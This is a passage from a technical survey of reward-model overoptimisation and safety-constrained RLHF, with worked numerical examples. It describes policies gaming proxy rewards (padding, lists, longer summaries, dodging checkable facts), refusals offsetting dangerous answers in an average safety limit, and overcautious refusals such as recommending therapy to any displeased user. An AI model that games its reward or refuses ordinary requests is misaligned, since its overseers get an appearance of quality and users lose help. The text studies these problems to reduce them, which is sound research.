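A developer who sees judged quality fall can stop training at the peak or change the method so that quality climbs higher before it falls. Changing the method is better than early stopping only if it raises the peak. If it only delays the fall, stopping the original run at its peak would have produced an equally good model.

Comparing only final scores can hide this difference. Suppose an ordinary run's win rate peaks at 62% and ends at 45%, while a run with a remedy climbs to 61% and stays there. The remedy is 16 points ahead at the end but one point behind when both runs are measured at their peaks. A fair comparison therefore covers the whole curve and gives the ordinary method its best settings and stopping point. A flatter curve still has some value, because a developer who misjudges the peak loses less.

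### Stopping on outside judgments

The most direct way to decide when to stop is to save checkpoints during training, have an outside judge compare them, and keep the best. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call this method simple, but expensive when people do the judging.

Sampling error makes it risky to stop at the first fall in measured win rate. If the true win rate rises by one point between two checkpoints and each rate is measured from 400 comparisons, the later checkpoint will still look worse 39% of the time. Training well past an apparent peak and choosing a checkpoint afterwards is safer. This takes only more computing time and judgments, since the earlier checkpoints are still available.

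Picking the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate also biases that rate upward. If ten checkpoints all have a true win rate of 55%, the highest measured rate will average about 59%. The developer should measure the chosen checkpoint again on fresh comparisons before reporting its win rate.

### What the KL penalty does

Most developers also subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the reference model. Gao and colleagues varied the weight of this penalty in reinforcement learning, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, but at any given KL divergence the penalised policies had no more gold reward than the unpenalised one. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold.

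Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. PPO already limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and the researchers did not know why.

If the penalty only stops the policy at some point on the curve, the developer still has to find the best point. Aouad and colleagues' rule, which ties the useful KL budget to the logarithm of the number of comparisons, is at most a rough guide.

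Later experiments are consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained policies roughly to convergence at several penalty weights. With a single reward model, the score from a larger outside model still fell once the penalty was weak enough. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used reward models trained on data with a quarter of the labels wrong. There, a penalty weight of 0.2 eliminated the fall but left the gold reward considerably lower, probably because a penalty that strong stops the policy short of its peak. Rafailov and colleagues also write that the penalty alone has proven inadequate, but they cite Gao and colleagues for this, so it is not independent evidence.

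In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a summariser with 1 billion parameters against an ordinary reward model, with and without the penalty. With the penalty, it ended 9.2 nats from the reference model and beat human-written summaries 40.2% of the time, according to a model judge. Without it, the summariser ended at 192.6 nats and won 7.2% of the time. But these figures describe final policies, so stopping the unpenalised run at around 9 nats might have worked just as well.

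*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) provides the best evidence that the form of the penalty matters. Its ordinary PPO run won 59.6% of comparisons with the dataset's own summaries, as judged by a gold model. Another run used the same reward model but switched partway through to penalizing distance from the current policy instead of the original one, and it won 67.5%. This change in effect weakens the penalty, and weakening the ordinary penalty also raised the gold score, so the original setting may have been too strong. Each figure comes from a single run, but the eight-point difference is large enough that a fair comparison between PPO and a new remedy requires tuning PPO's penalty first.

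### Holding a reward at its useful level

Limiting KL divergence controls the reward-model score only indirectly; Moskovitz and colleagues instead constrain the score itself. They train the policy to reach the score at which quality peaks, which they call the proxy point, without going past it.

They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations, using two automatic rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched a real person's reply, and the other whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking or informing. They first optimised each reward alone, without a KL penalty, and tracked the average of several other measures of wording and variety, which they used in place of human ratings. As each reward rose, this average rose and then fell.

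When two rewards are correlated, raising one also changes the other, so the scores at which quality peaks have to be found jointly. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface that predicts quality from both scores. Its highest point was at a different pair of scores from the two peaks found separately. That point is a prediction and may not match any policy they had trained.

The final training run maximises a main objective while holding each reward at its target. Every reward has a weight (a Lagrange multiplier) that changes during training:

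new weight = old weight + step size × (target − current average reward)

If the target reward is 0.40 and the policy averages 0.35, the weight grows and training pushes the reward up. If the average is 0.45, the weight shrinks and can become negative, which makes training push the reward back down.

Finding the targets takes several training runs. Another version uses less compute by searching for them during a single run, measuring quality at intervals and adjusting the targets. Moskovitz and colleagues report that their constraints improved evaluation scores, but they measured quality automatically, on one dataset and with a very small model, so the result is only modest evidence about what people would prefer.

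*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single learned reward model. It trains the model to reach the target score while staying as close as possible to the reference model. The researchers located the proxy point several times and used the most conservative result. This protects against setting the target too high, but gives up some quality if the true peak is higher. A target applies to only one reward model, because retraining the reward model can change the zero point and scale of its scores.

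### Calibrating n

With best-of-n, the developer chooses n instead of deciding when to stop a training run. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows how to choose n using a sample of answers that have both a proxy score and a true reward. The true reward can come from a model judge or a reward model that takes more compute to run.

As before, let u be an answer's rank by proxy score, from 0 to 1, and let q(u) be the average true reward at that rank. Best-of-n selects rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so

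average quality at n = ∫ q(u) × n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The density changes with n at the rate (1 + n ln u)·uⁿ⁻¹. This is positive for ranks above exp(−1/n), so increasing n makes those answers more likely and all others less likely. At n = 10 the answers that gain are the top 9.5%, and at n = 100 they are the top 1%. Quality is highest where the effects of these changes cancel:

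∫ q(u) × (1 + n ln u)·uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates q(u) from the sample and solves this equation for n.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the true reward at rank u is q(u) = u − 0.5u²⁰. It rises until u is about 0.89, then falls to 0.5 at u = 1. The average of uᵃ under best-of-n is n/(n + a), so the average true reward is n/(n + 1) − 0.5n/(n + 20). This average is 0.48 at n = 1, peaks at 0.75 at n = 8, and falls to 0.57 by n = 100.

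Solving the equation finds the best n only if there is a single peak. Khalaf and colleagues prove that average quality has at most one turning point, for any true reward that is bounded and never negative, if the selection method meets two conditions. Stronger selection must consistently shift probability from lower-ranked to higher-ranked answers, and the proportional change in an answer's probability must increase continuously with its rank. Best-of-n meets both.

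That conclusion is too broad. Suppose the bottom half of answers by proxy score are bad, the next 49% good, the next 0.99% bad and the top 0.01% good. Best-of-n selects a good answer 49% of the time at n = 1, 93% at n = 6, 6% at n = 500 and 99% at n = 50,000. The conclusion holds for best-of-n if q(u) changes direction at most once. A developer should therefore plot the estimated quality over the whole range of n before trusting the solution.

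The calibration sample also has to include enough high-ranking answers. Only about one in 1,000 randomly chosen answers is in the top 0.1%, yet answers in that range largely determine whether n should go beyond 1,000. It makes sense to judge a larger share of the top-ranked answers and correct for this in the average.

Another option is to keep n fixed and select less strictly. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues favour limiting the proxy's influence on the choice rather than searching harder. Soft best-of-n does this by choosing among the n answers with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). The choice is random at λ = 0 and approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows.

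Khalaf and colleagues tested soft selection in an artificial setting where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of answers. With λ tuned, it gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from n = 50 upwards. But this comparison holds n fixed, and ordinary best-of-n could have avoided much of the loss by using a smaller n. In a more realistic test, they trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model. Tuning λ reached the peak true reward without the later fall, but raising that peak takes a better proxy. Where the proxy disagreed with the gold model from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

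### Ensembles of reward models

One way to improve the score is to combine several reward models. If their errors differ, an answer that exploits one of them should get ordinary scores from the others. For example, one of five reward models might greatly overrate a padded answer that the other four score normally. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

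| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.3, 1.2, 1.4, 1.3, 1.3 | 1.30 | 1.2 | 1.30 |
| Padded | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 3.0 | 1.40 | 0.9 | 1.08 |

The mean still favours the padded answer, but the other two rules reject it. They would also reject it if the fifth model were right and the answer were excellent, so these cautious rules lose some good answers.

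The lowest score is meaningful only if the models share a zero point, which training on comparisons doesn't set. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training penalty that pushes the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. With 44-million-parameter reward models and best-of-n up to n = 12,500, the lowest-score and variance rules showed no overoptimisation, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Using the mean score did lead to overoptimisation with the noisy labels. At n = 12,500, ensembles improved on the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Some single models were past their peak at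 that n, so these figures overstate the gain over a single model used with its best n.

With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced the fall but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold reward, whereas a single model needed a weight of 0.2. Five models did little better than four. The models' disagreement also provides a warning that takes little compute. When PPO optimised the mean score, the variance between the models' scores roughly tripled during training with clean labels.

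Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human labels. Reward models that start from the same language model share errors. To reduce these errors, they pretrained five versions of T5 at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and trained five reward models from each version. The 25 models for each task and size were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two models from different versions chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time.

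At the largest model size, averaging the scores of five reward models built from different pretrained versions gave best-of-n summaries that beat the untuned model's 90% of the time. Five reward models from the same pretrained version gave 87.3%, and a single model averaged 85.3%. The extra diversity requires pretraining five models, which takes far more compute than training five reward models from one. A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons judged these summaries. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model as the judge, ensembles still did better than single models, but this judge's win rates showed more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning.

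Ensembles also failed in predictable ways. About 8% of the answers in one conversation dataset were lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's answers were. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual consistency, however, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. The ensemble members all gave these changes higher scores, so penalising disagreement between members couldn't prevent the changes.

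*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical account of both outcomes. As an ensemble grows, the resulting policy approaches the one that training would produce if the members' average had no random error. This is the policy for the true reward if the members are unbiased, or for the biased reward if they share a bias. For example, suppose the shared error and each model's own error each have a variance of 1. Averaging five models reduces the total error variance from 2 to 1.2, but no number of models can reduce it below 1.

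This probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Human labelers share habits, such as a liking for lists, that affect their labels. Labels from a gold model with random mistakes reflect fewer of these habits, so Eisenstein and colleagues' results are the better guide for developers who use human comparisons.

### Marking down unfamiliar answers

A pessimistic reward model gives a low score to any answer it has no good evidence for. Xu and colleagues start from an ordinary reward model and train it further on an objective with two parts:

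(average score of best-of-n answers − average score of reference answers) + β × loss on human comparisons

Here β sets how much weight is given to predicting the human choices. Training minimises the whole expression, so it lowers the scores of the answers that best-of-n would select, unless the human comparisons support those scores. The method is called PET and used n = 64 for this step.

PET prevented the collapse described earlier. Without a KL penalty, the summariser trained on the pessimistic score won 40.8% of comparisons with human summaries, compared with 7.2% in the earlier collapse, even though it ended 114 nats from the reference model. But the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty had already reached 40.2%. PET's summaries won 50.1% to 72.0% of direct comparisons with six alternatives, so PET may have been slightly better than the comparisons with human summaries suggest.

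Results were more favourable with best-of-n sampling, where the pessimistic score gave win rates of 36.6% to 39.2% for n between 16 and 128, compared with 28.4% to 34.2% for the ordinary score. The ordinary score's win rate had not fallen by n = 128, so PET seems to have improved the ranking of answers as well as making the score harder to exploit.

Pessimism gave worse results when the policy stayed close to the reference model. With a KL penalty, PPO on the pessimistic score reached 36.0%, about four points less than PPO on the ordinary score at a similar distance. This may be because PET lowers the scores of good answers along with bad ones, which matters more when the policy can't move far to find others.

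Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead leave the reward model unchanged and subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity. They train a small network on typical answers to reproduce the reward model's internal features, the numbers it computes partway through scoring. The network should do this well for answers like those it has seen and badly for unusual ones. Best-of-n then uses

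cautious score = reward − λ × prediction error

The network must not reproduce the features too accurately. A larger version was more accurate but gave worse results, apparently because it could also reproduce the features of unusual answers.

Yu and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model and trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They measured correctness rather than preference on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks. The table compares each remedy with the ordinary reward model, both at its best and under the strongest optimisation tested, which is PPO with no KL penalty for PET and best-of-512 for caution.

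| Remedy and task | Best without it | Best with it | Strongest optimisation without it | Strongest optimisation with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET, summaries | 40.2% | 40.8% | 7.2% | 40.8% |
| Caution, GSM8K | 79.3% | 82.6% | 71.5% | 81.1% |
| Caution, MATH-500 | 11.5% | 12.3% | 8.5% | 10.1% |
| Caution, BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 18.5% | 1.7% | 11.0% |

Both remedies help far more after the peak than at it. Caution clearly raised the peak only on GSM8K, and the confidence intervals overlap on the other two benchmarks. On those two, selecting the most familiar answer without using the reward model gave even higher peaks, 13.6% and 22.9%. The reward model evidently scored answers to harder problems poorly, and no adjustment for unfamiliarity would fix that.

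In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th. For another question, caution moved a short, correct answer from 976th to first. The wrong answer had also ignored the required format, which probably made it look unusual. Caution could push down a correct but unconventional solution for the same reason. Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier method by Huang and colleagues (2025) as too cautious in this way. They say it keeps quality from falling as n grows but struggles to beat ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

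### Fresh comparisons

A more direct remedy for unfamiliar answers is to have people compare them. The developer trains the policy for a while, collects comparisons of its new answers, trains a new reward model and continues. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict how much this would help.

For one round that moves the policy a distance d, where d = √KL, the formula gives a gold reward of d(α − β ln d). Now divide the same distance equally among k rounds. Each round covers d/k and gains

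(d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k))

Since ln(d/k) = ln d − ln k, adding up k such rounds gives

d × (α − β ln d + β ln k)

The extra gain over a single round is therefore βd ln k. With the earlier invented values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, one round peaks at 0.90 when d = 4.5, while four rounds over the same distance would give about 2.14.

The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The distances add up if KL keeps growing with the square of the number of training steps, as it roughly did in Gao and colleagues' unpenalised runs. If each round moved the policy in an unrelated direction, the KL divergences would be closer to additive, and the total distance would grow more slowly. The assumption that α and β stay constant is also doubtful if the developer has to divide a fixed number of comparisons among the rounds. Splitting 20,000 comparisons into ten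 separate sets would leave 2,000 for each reward model, and Gao and colleagues' reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000.

The formula also can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds, because it implies that k rounds, each stopped at its own peak, would always gain k times as much as one. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail once k is too large or the distance per round is too small. Retraining also doesn't help with losses that the α term captures, such as selection on noise.

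In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, overoptimisation shrank but did not disappear over four rounds of retraining, which fits the direction of the prediction. Testing the predicted size of the effect would require an experiment that divides the same total distance into one, two, four and eight rounds. If the formula is right, each doubling of the number of rounds should add the same amount of gold reward.

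### Reweighting old comparisons

New comparisons cost money, so Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old ones. Their reward model first learns from answers written by the reference model. As the policy changes, some of those answers become more typical of what it now writes, and others less so. They retrain the reward model with each comparison weighted by

(policy(A) / reference(A)) × (policy(B) / reference(B))

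where A and B are the two answers. If the policy is now three times as likely as the reference model to write A and half as likely to write B, the comparison has a weight of 1.5. With enough data, this gives the same reward model as collecting new comparisons of the current policy's answers. It requires knowing how likely the reference model was to write every answer in the dataset, which is a problem if the answers came from an unknown model.

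In practice, the weights vary enormously for long answers, and a few comparisons can dominate. Ackermann and colleagues reduce this variation by raising the weights to the power 0.001, among other adjustments. A weight of a million becomes 1.014, so the final weights are nearly equal and apply much less of the correction that the theory calls for.

The full method retrains the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and moves the KL penalty's reference point to the current policy. In summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter model, summaries from ordinary PPO won 62.9% of comparisons with the dataset's summaries, averaged over three seeds. One reweighting raised this to 71.4%, and two raised it to 73.6%. With GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, as both labeller and judge, the corresponding win rates were 57.0%, 62.9% and 70.4%.

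Tuning the penalty weight improved ordinary PPO, but not to the level of the full method, so the full method does seem to raise the best attainable quality. Reweighting may not be the main reason, because moving the penalty's reference point produced most of the gain in the single-run comparison described earlier. Adding one reweighting raised the win rate only from 67.5% to 68.6%, and a second raised it to 71.7%. A developer could try moving the reference point first, since that does not require retraining the reward model.

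### A choice between three checkpoints

Suppose a developer has saved three checkpoints from one training run. People have compared 1,000 answers from each checkpoint with the reference model's answers. The figures are invented.

| Checkpoint | Average score | KL (nats) | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 8 | 60% | 57.0–63.0% |
| B | 1.7 | 18 | 62% | 59.0–65.0% |
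| C | 2.3 | 45 | 57% | 53.9–60.1% |

The developer can rule out C, which has the highest score but is probably worse than B. The confidence intervals for their win rates overlap slightly, but B's win rate is 5 points higher, with an interval of 0.7 to 9.3 points for the difference. C's reward-model score is 0.6 higher than B's, which implies that people would prefer C about 65% of the time, while the judges' win rates imply about 45%.

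Choosing between A and B is harder. B leads by 2 points, with an interval from −2.3 to 6.3, so there is a roughly four-in-five chance that it is better. The score is already a poor guide between the two, since it implies that people would prefer B 62% of the time, while the win rates imply 52%. The developer would need about 4,400 direct comparisons, costing around $4,400, to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small preference.

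If only the judges' preference matters, the developer should take B without paying for more comparisons. If the judges can't be relied on to notice false claims or flattery, A may be the better choice, because B has moved 10 nats further from the reference model for an uncertain gain of 2 points. Checking a few hundred answers from each for those faults would cost much less than 4,400 comparisons, and a clear difference in how often the faults occur should outweigh the 2 points.

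## Setting a safety limit alongside the reward

A developer can build a limit on harm into training instead of checking checkpoints for harmful answers. This requires measuring harm separately from helpfulness, because the most helpful answer can be harmful, such as a workable plan for someone who wants to rob a bank.

### How one score hides the conflict

Suppose a developer scores each answer as helpfulness minus harm. A detailed answer with 4 for helpfulness and 3 for harm scores 1, and so does a refusal with 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harm. If the average score rises during training, the developer can't tell whether the policy has become more useful or only more cautious.

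Bai and colleagues collected two sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for assistance and picked the more helpful of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Preference models trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other. Models trained on a mixture of the two learned both preferences, and larger models did so more reliably. Giving the harmlessness data ten times the weight cut accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

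Many of the policies that Bai and colleagues trained early in the project gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. They then looked at the scores for helpfulness and harmlessness prompts separately. The harmlessness score had risen into the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, while the helpfulness score was still in the ordinary range. They concluded that training had gone too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness.

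They give two reasons. First, refusal is easy to learn, since the policy only has to recognise a harmful request and reply with something like "I can't answer that". Second, crowdworkers always picked the more harmful reply, so conversations got worse as they went on and the data contained no good answers to harmful requests, such as explaining why the request is harmful and trying to talk the user out of it. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

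### Separate labels and a cost with a fixed zero

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separate helpfulness from harmlessness in both labelling and training. A labeller first marks each answer as safe or harmful. An answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, financial crime and privacy violation. The labeller then compares answers to the same prompt on helpfulness and, separately, on harmlessness. For the prompt "How to become a serial killer", a full answer ranks higher on helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness.

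Labellers also agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%).

The reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons in the usual way. The cost model learns to give a higher number to the more harmful answer. Comparisons alone would leave its zero point arbitrary, as they do for reward scores, so a limit of zero would mean nothing. The safe and harmful labels fix the zero. Dai and colleagues imagine an answer to each prompt that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and harmful, and give it a cost of 0. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the probability that an answer with cost C is on the harmful side:

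P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−C))

A cost of 2 means 88%, and a cost of −2 means 12%. For each pair, the training penalty is the sum of the usual term for the comparison and a term for each answer's label, calculated in the same way.

Suppose the cost model gives a harmful answer 1.5 and a safe one −0.5. The comparison term is 0.13, the harmful answer's label term is 0.20 and the safe answer's is 0.47, for a total of 0.80. Adding 2 to both costs leaves the comparison term at 0.13 and lowers the harmful answer's label term to 0.03, but the safe answer's cost becomes 1.5 and its label term rises to 1.70. The total rises to 1.86, so training pushes the costs back towards the boundary.

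### Reward under a limit

Dai and colleagues would ideally maximise the average reward while keeping the cost of every possible answer at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limit the average instead:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ L

They set L to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in the next two. To enforce the limit, they train the policy on reward − λ × cost, along with the usual KL penalty. The Lagrange multiplier λ acts as a price on harm, and it changes during training:

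new ln λ = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − L)

The multiplier λ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Updating the logarithm of λ keeps it positive, whereas the weights in Moskovitz and colleagues' method need not be positive.

If λ = 1, α = 0.04, L = −3 and the average cost is −1, the new ln λ is 0 + 0.04 × 1 × 2 = 0.08, so λ rises to 1.083. The table shows the effect on two invented answers to one prompt. The detailed answer has reward 2.0 and cost 1.0, and the cautious answer has reward 0.5 and cost −0.4.

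| Average cost | λ after the update | Detailed answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (above the limit) | 1.083 | 0.917 | 0.933 |
| −3 (at the limit) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| −5 (below the limit) | 0.923 | 1.077 | 0.869 |

Here, a single update is enough to make training favour the cautious answer. Once the policy is well within the limit, the penalty for harm drops and training favours helpfulness again. This is meant to prevent the excess caution that Bai and colleagues saw.

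### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that follows simple instructions. In each of three rounds, they collected answers from the latest model, had people label them, trained new reward and cost models, and tuned the policy again. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model with prompts and added the successful ones to the prompt set.

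Human judges rated the final model 363.86 Elo points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 237.98 points above for harmlessness. Those gaps correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of direct comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 244.91 and 268.31 points. The share of answers that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

Both measures improved a great deal, but every round changed the prompts, the labels and both scoring models, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the limit. A narrower test used the first round's answers and replaced the separate labels with a single overall preference. Ordinary training on that preference made the model notably more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

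The starting model was also old and weak. It was built on the first LLaMA model, and more than half of its answers to the evaluation prompts were harmful. A model that already refuses most harmful requests has far less to gain from the method. Dai and colleagues tested only single exchanges, so the results don't cover a user who works towards a harmful request over several turns.

### What a limit on the average permits

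*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) gives an example with two answers, one with a safety cost of −10 and the other with a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation".

Under Dai and colleagues' formula, an answer with a cost of −5 has a 0.7% chance of being harmful, and one with a cost of −10 has a 0.005% chance. That difference matters little in practice, but lowering a refusal's cost from −5 to −10 reduces the average cost as much as lowering a dangerous answer's cost from +5 to 0. More emphatic refusals can therefore offset dangerous answers in the average.

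Peng and colleagues tested this on a model whose average cost was already below the limit, though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average limit didn't make it safer. They then penalised max(cost, 0), which counts every safe answer as zero, and the number of unsafe answers fell. In their two-answer example the penalised costs are 0 and 5, so only a change to the dangerous answer can lower the average.

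A limit on average cost can also allow rare, very harmful answers. A policy with a cost of −2 on every answer has the same average as one with −2.2 on 99% of its answers and +17.8 on the other 1%. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) therefore constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its method, RAD, sorts the policy's costs and the reference model's costs from lowest to highest and compares them rank by rank. It adds up the gaps wherever the policy's cost is lower and requires the total to reach a set amount. A developer can give the highest-cost ranks more weight, or count only those.

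The total leaves out ranks where the policy is worse than the reference model, so a policy can reach the required amount and still have a worse tail. The guarantee holds fully only if there are no such ranks. The researchers report that these ranks typically almost disappear by the end of training.

When RAD counted only the worst answers, the cost model classified 97% of the policy's answers as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, but the same cost model had been used in training. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts, GPT-4o-mini rated RAD's answer less harmful in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. That gap is smaller than the variation between training runs.

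### Limits with a stated confidence

A measured average cost is an estimate, and the true average may be above the limit even when the measured one is below it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. It trains the policy under a deliberately strict limit and then tests it on prompts held back from training. The policy passes if

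average cost + t × s / √m ≤ limit

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of test answers, and t depends on the confidence required. For 90% confidence and a large m, t is about 1.28.

Suppose 400 test answers have an average cost of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 4. The left-hand side is −0.3 + 1.28 × 4/20, or −0.04, which is below the limit of zero, so the policy passes. With an average of −0.2, the result would be +0.06, so the method would return no model and the developer could keep the old one.

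The procedure guarantees at most a 10% chance of returning a policy whose true average cost is above the limit. This doesn't mean that 90% of answers are safe, since a policy that gave costs of −10 and +5 equally often would pass the test easily. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, but prompts from people searching for weak spots won't. The formula also assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful when harm is rare and extreme. If one answer in 1,000 is disastrous, a test of 400 answers has a 67% chance of containing none.

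HC-RLHF tests the language model on held-out prompts but uses the same cost model as in training, so a kind of harm that the cost model misses during training will also get through the test. The cost model was trained only on comparisons, without the safe and harmful labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF, so its limit of zero doesn't mark a boundary that people have drawn between safe and harmful answers.

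In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials would all succeed only 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. However, the trials measured harm by the learned cost rather than by human judgment.

### A fixed penalty

Adjusting λ during training can make the training unstable. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep λ fixed and apply the penalty only when the average cost is over the limit:

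average reward − λ × max(average cost − limit, 0)

If all rewards lie between 0 and R, breaking the limit can never gain more than R in average reward. The best policy under this objective will therefore exceed the limit by at most R/λ. With R = 10 and λ = 100, the average cost can be at most 0.1 too high. (Pandit and colleagues state the same bound for rewards between −R and R, but the possible gain is then 2R, so the bound should be 2R/λ.)

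This guarantee applies to the average cost of the best possible policy, which training may not find. The researchers also chose a moderate λ by experiment, without using R, so the theorem doesn't show how closely their own policy met the limit.

Their cost model limits how much very safe answers can compensate for unsafe ones, because it is a classifier whose output runs from 0 for safe to 1 for unsafe. With a limit of 0.1 on the average cost, at most a tenth of the answers can have a cost of 1. But a mildly harmful answer and a catastrophic one can both have a cost close to 1.

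People compared the resulting policy with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. They judged the new policy less harmful on 677 and Safe RLHF less harmful on 455. They also picked the new policy as more helpful somewhat more often than Safe RLHF. Since the two methods differ in both the penalty and the cost model, the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

### Applying the trade-off while answers are generated

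A developer can also apply a limit without changing the model's weights. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called LARA, which finds a suitable λ from a small set of prompts and then selects answers by reward − λ × cost, for example with best-of-n.

The search for λ uses the first section's formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with reward − λ × cost in place of the score. This policy's average cost never increases as λ rises, so a simple search finds the λ at which the average cost meets the limit.

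Suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives two answers equally often. The detailed answer has reward 2 and cost 1, and the cautious answer has reward 0 and cost −1.

| λ | Chance of the detailed answer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 1.55 | 25% | −0.5 |
| 2 | 12% | −0.76 |

For a limit of zero, the search would stop at λ = 1. A larger λ would make the answers more cautious than the limit requires.

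As in Safe RLHF, the limit applies to the average cost, so very safe answers can still offset dangerous ones. The researchers also prove that the estimated λ will be close to the ideal one, given enough prompts and sampled answers, if later prompts resemble the ones used to find λ. They say that the limit carries over directly to best-of-n, but best-of-n only approximates the policy in the formula. In their tests with two 3-billion-parameter models, the chosen λ did put best-of-n's average cost at the limit. For methods that steer the model token by token, they describe λ as a heuristic, with no guarantee that the limit holds.

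When scored by reward and cost models, LARA with best-of-n balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best among the methods that don't change the model's weights, though Safe RLHF did better. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same answers, its ratings for best-of-n hardly changed with λ. The researchers argue that GPT-4o-mini merges the two qualities, since its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That may be right, but its ratings would also hardly change if λ mainly altered features that affect cost models' scores but not other judges' ratings.

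### When the cost model is wrong

All these methods limit the cost model's output, which is a proxy for harm just as the reward is a proxy for quality. A policy can satisfy the limit by producing harmful answers that the cost model misses, or by avoiding harmless answers that the cost model wrongly flags.

Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model flags many safe answers as harmful. Of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF policy, it marked only 94 as safe. Their own cost model marked 786 as safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of those. Safe RLHF's cost model had therefore flagged at least 620 safe answers as harmful. In one case, a novelist asked how a character might pick a lock, and the model flagged a reply that suggested calling a locksmith. The researchers think the model reacts more to alarming words than to meaning.

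They also blame the training comparisons. Five answers to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so they argue the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe answer over the boundary. But Dai and colleagues' training penalty counts both answers' safety labels in every comparison, so the labels aren't outnumbered in this way.

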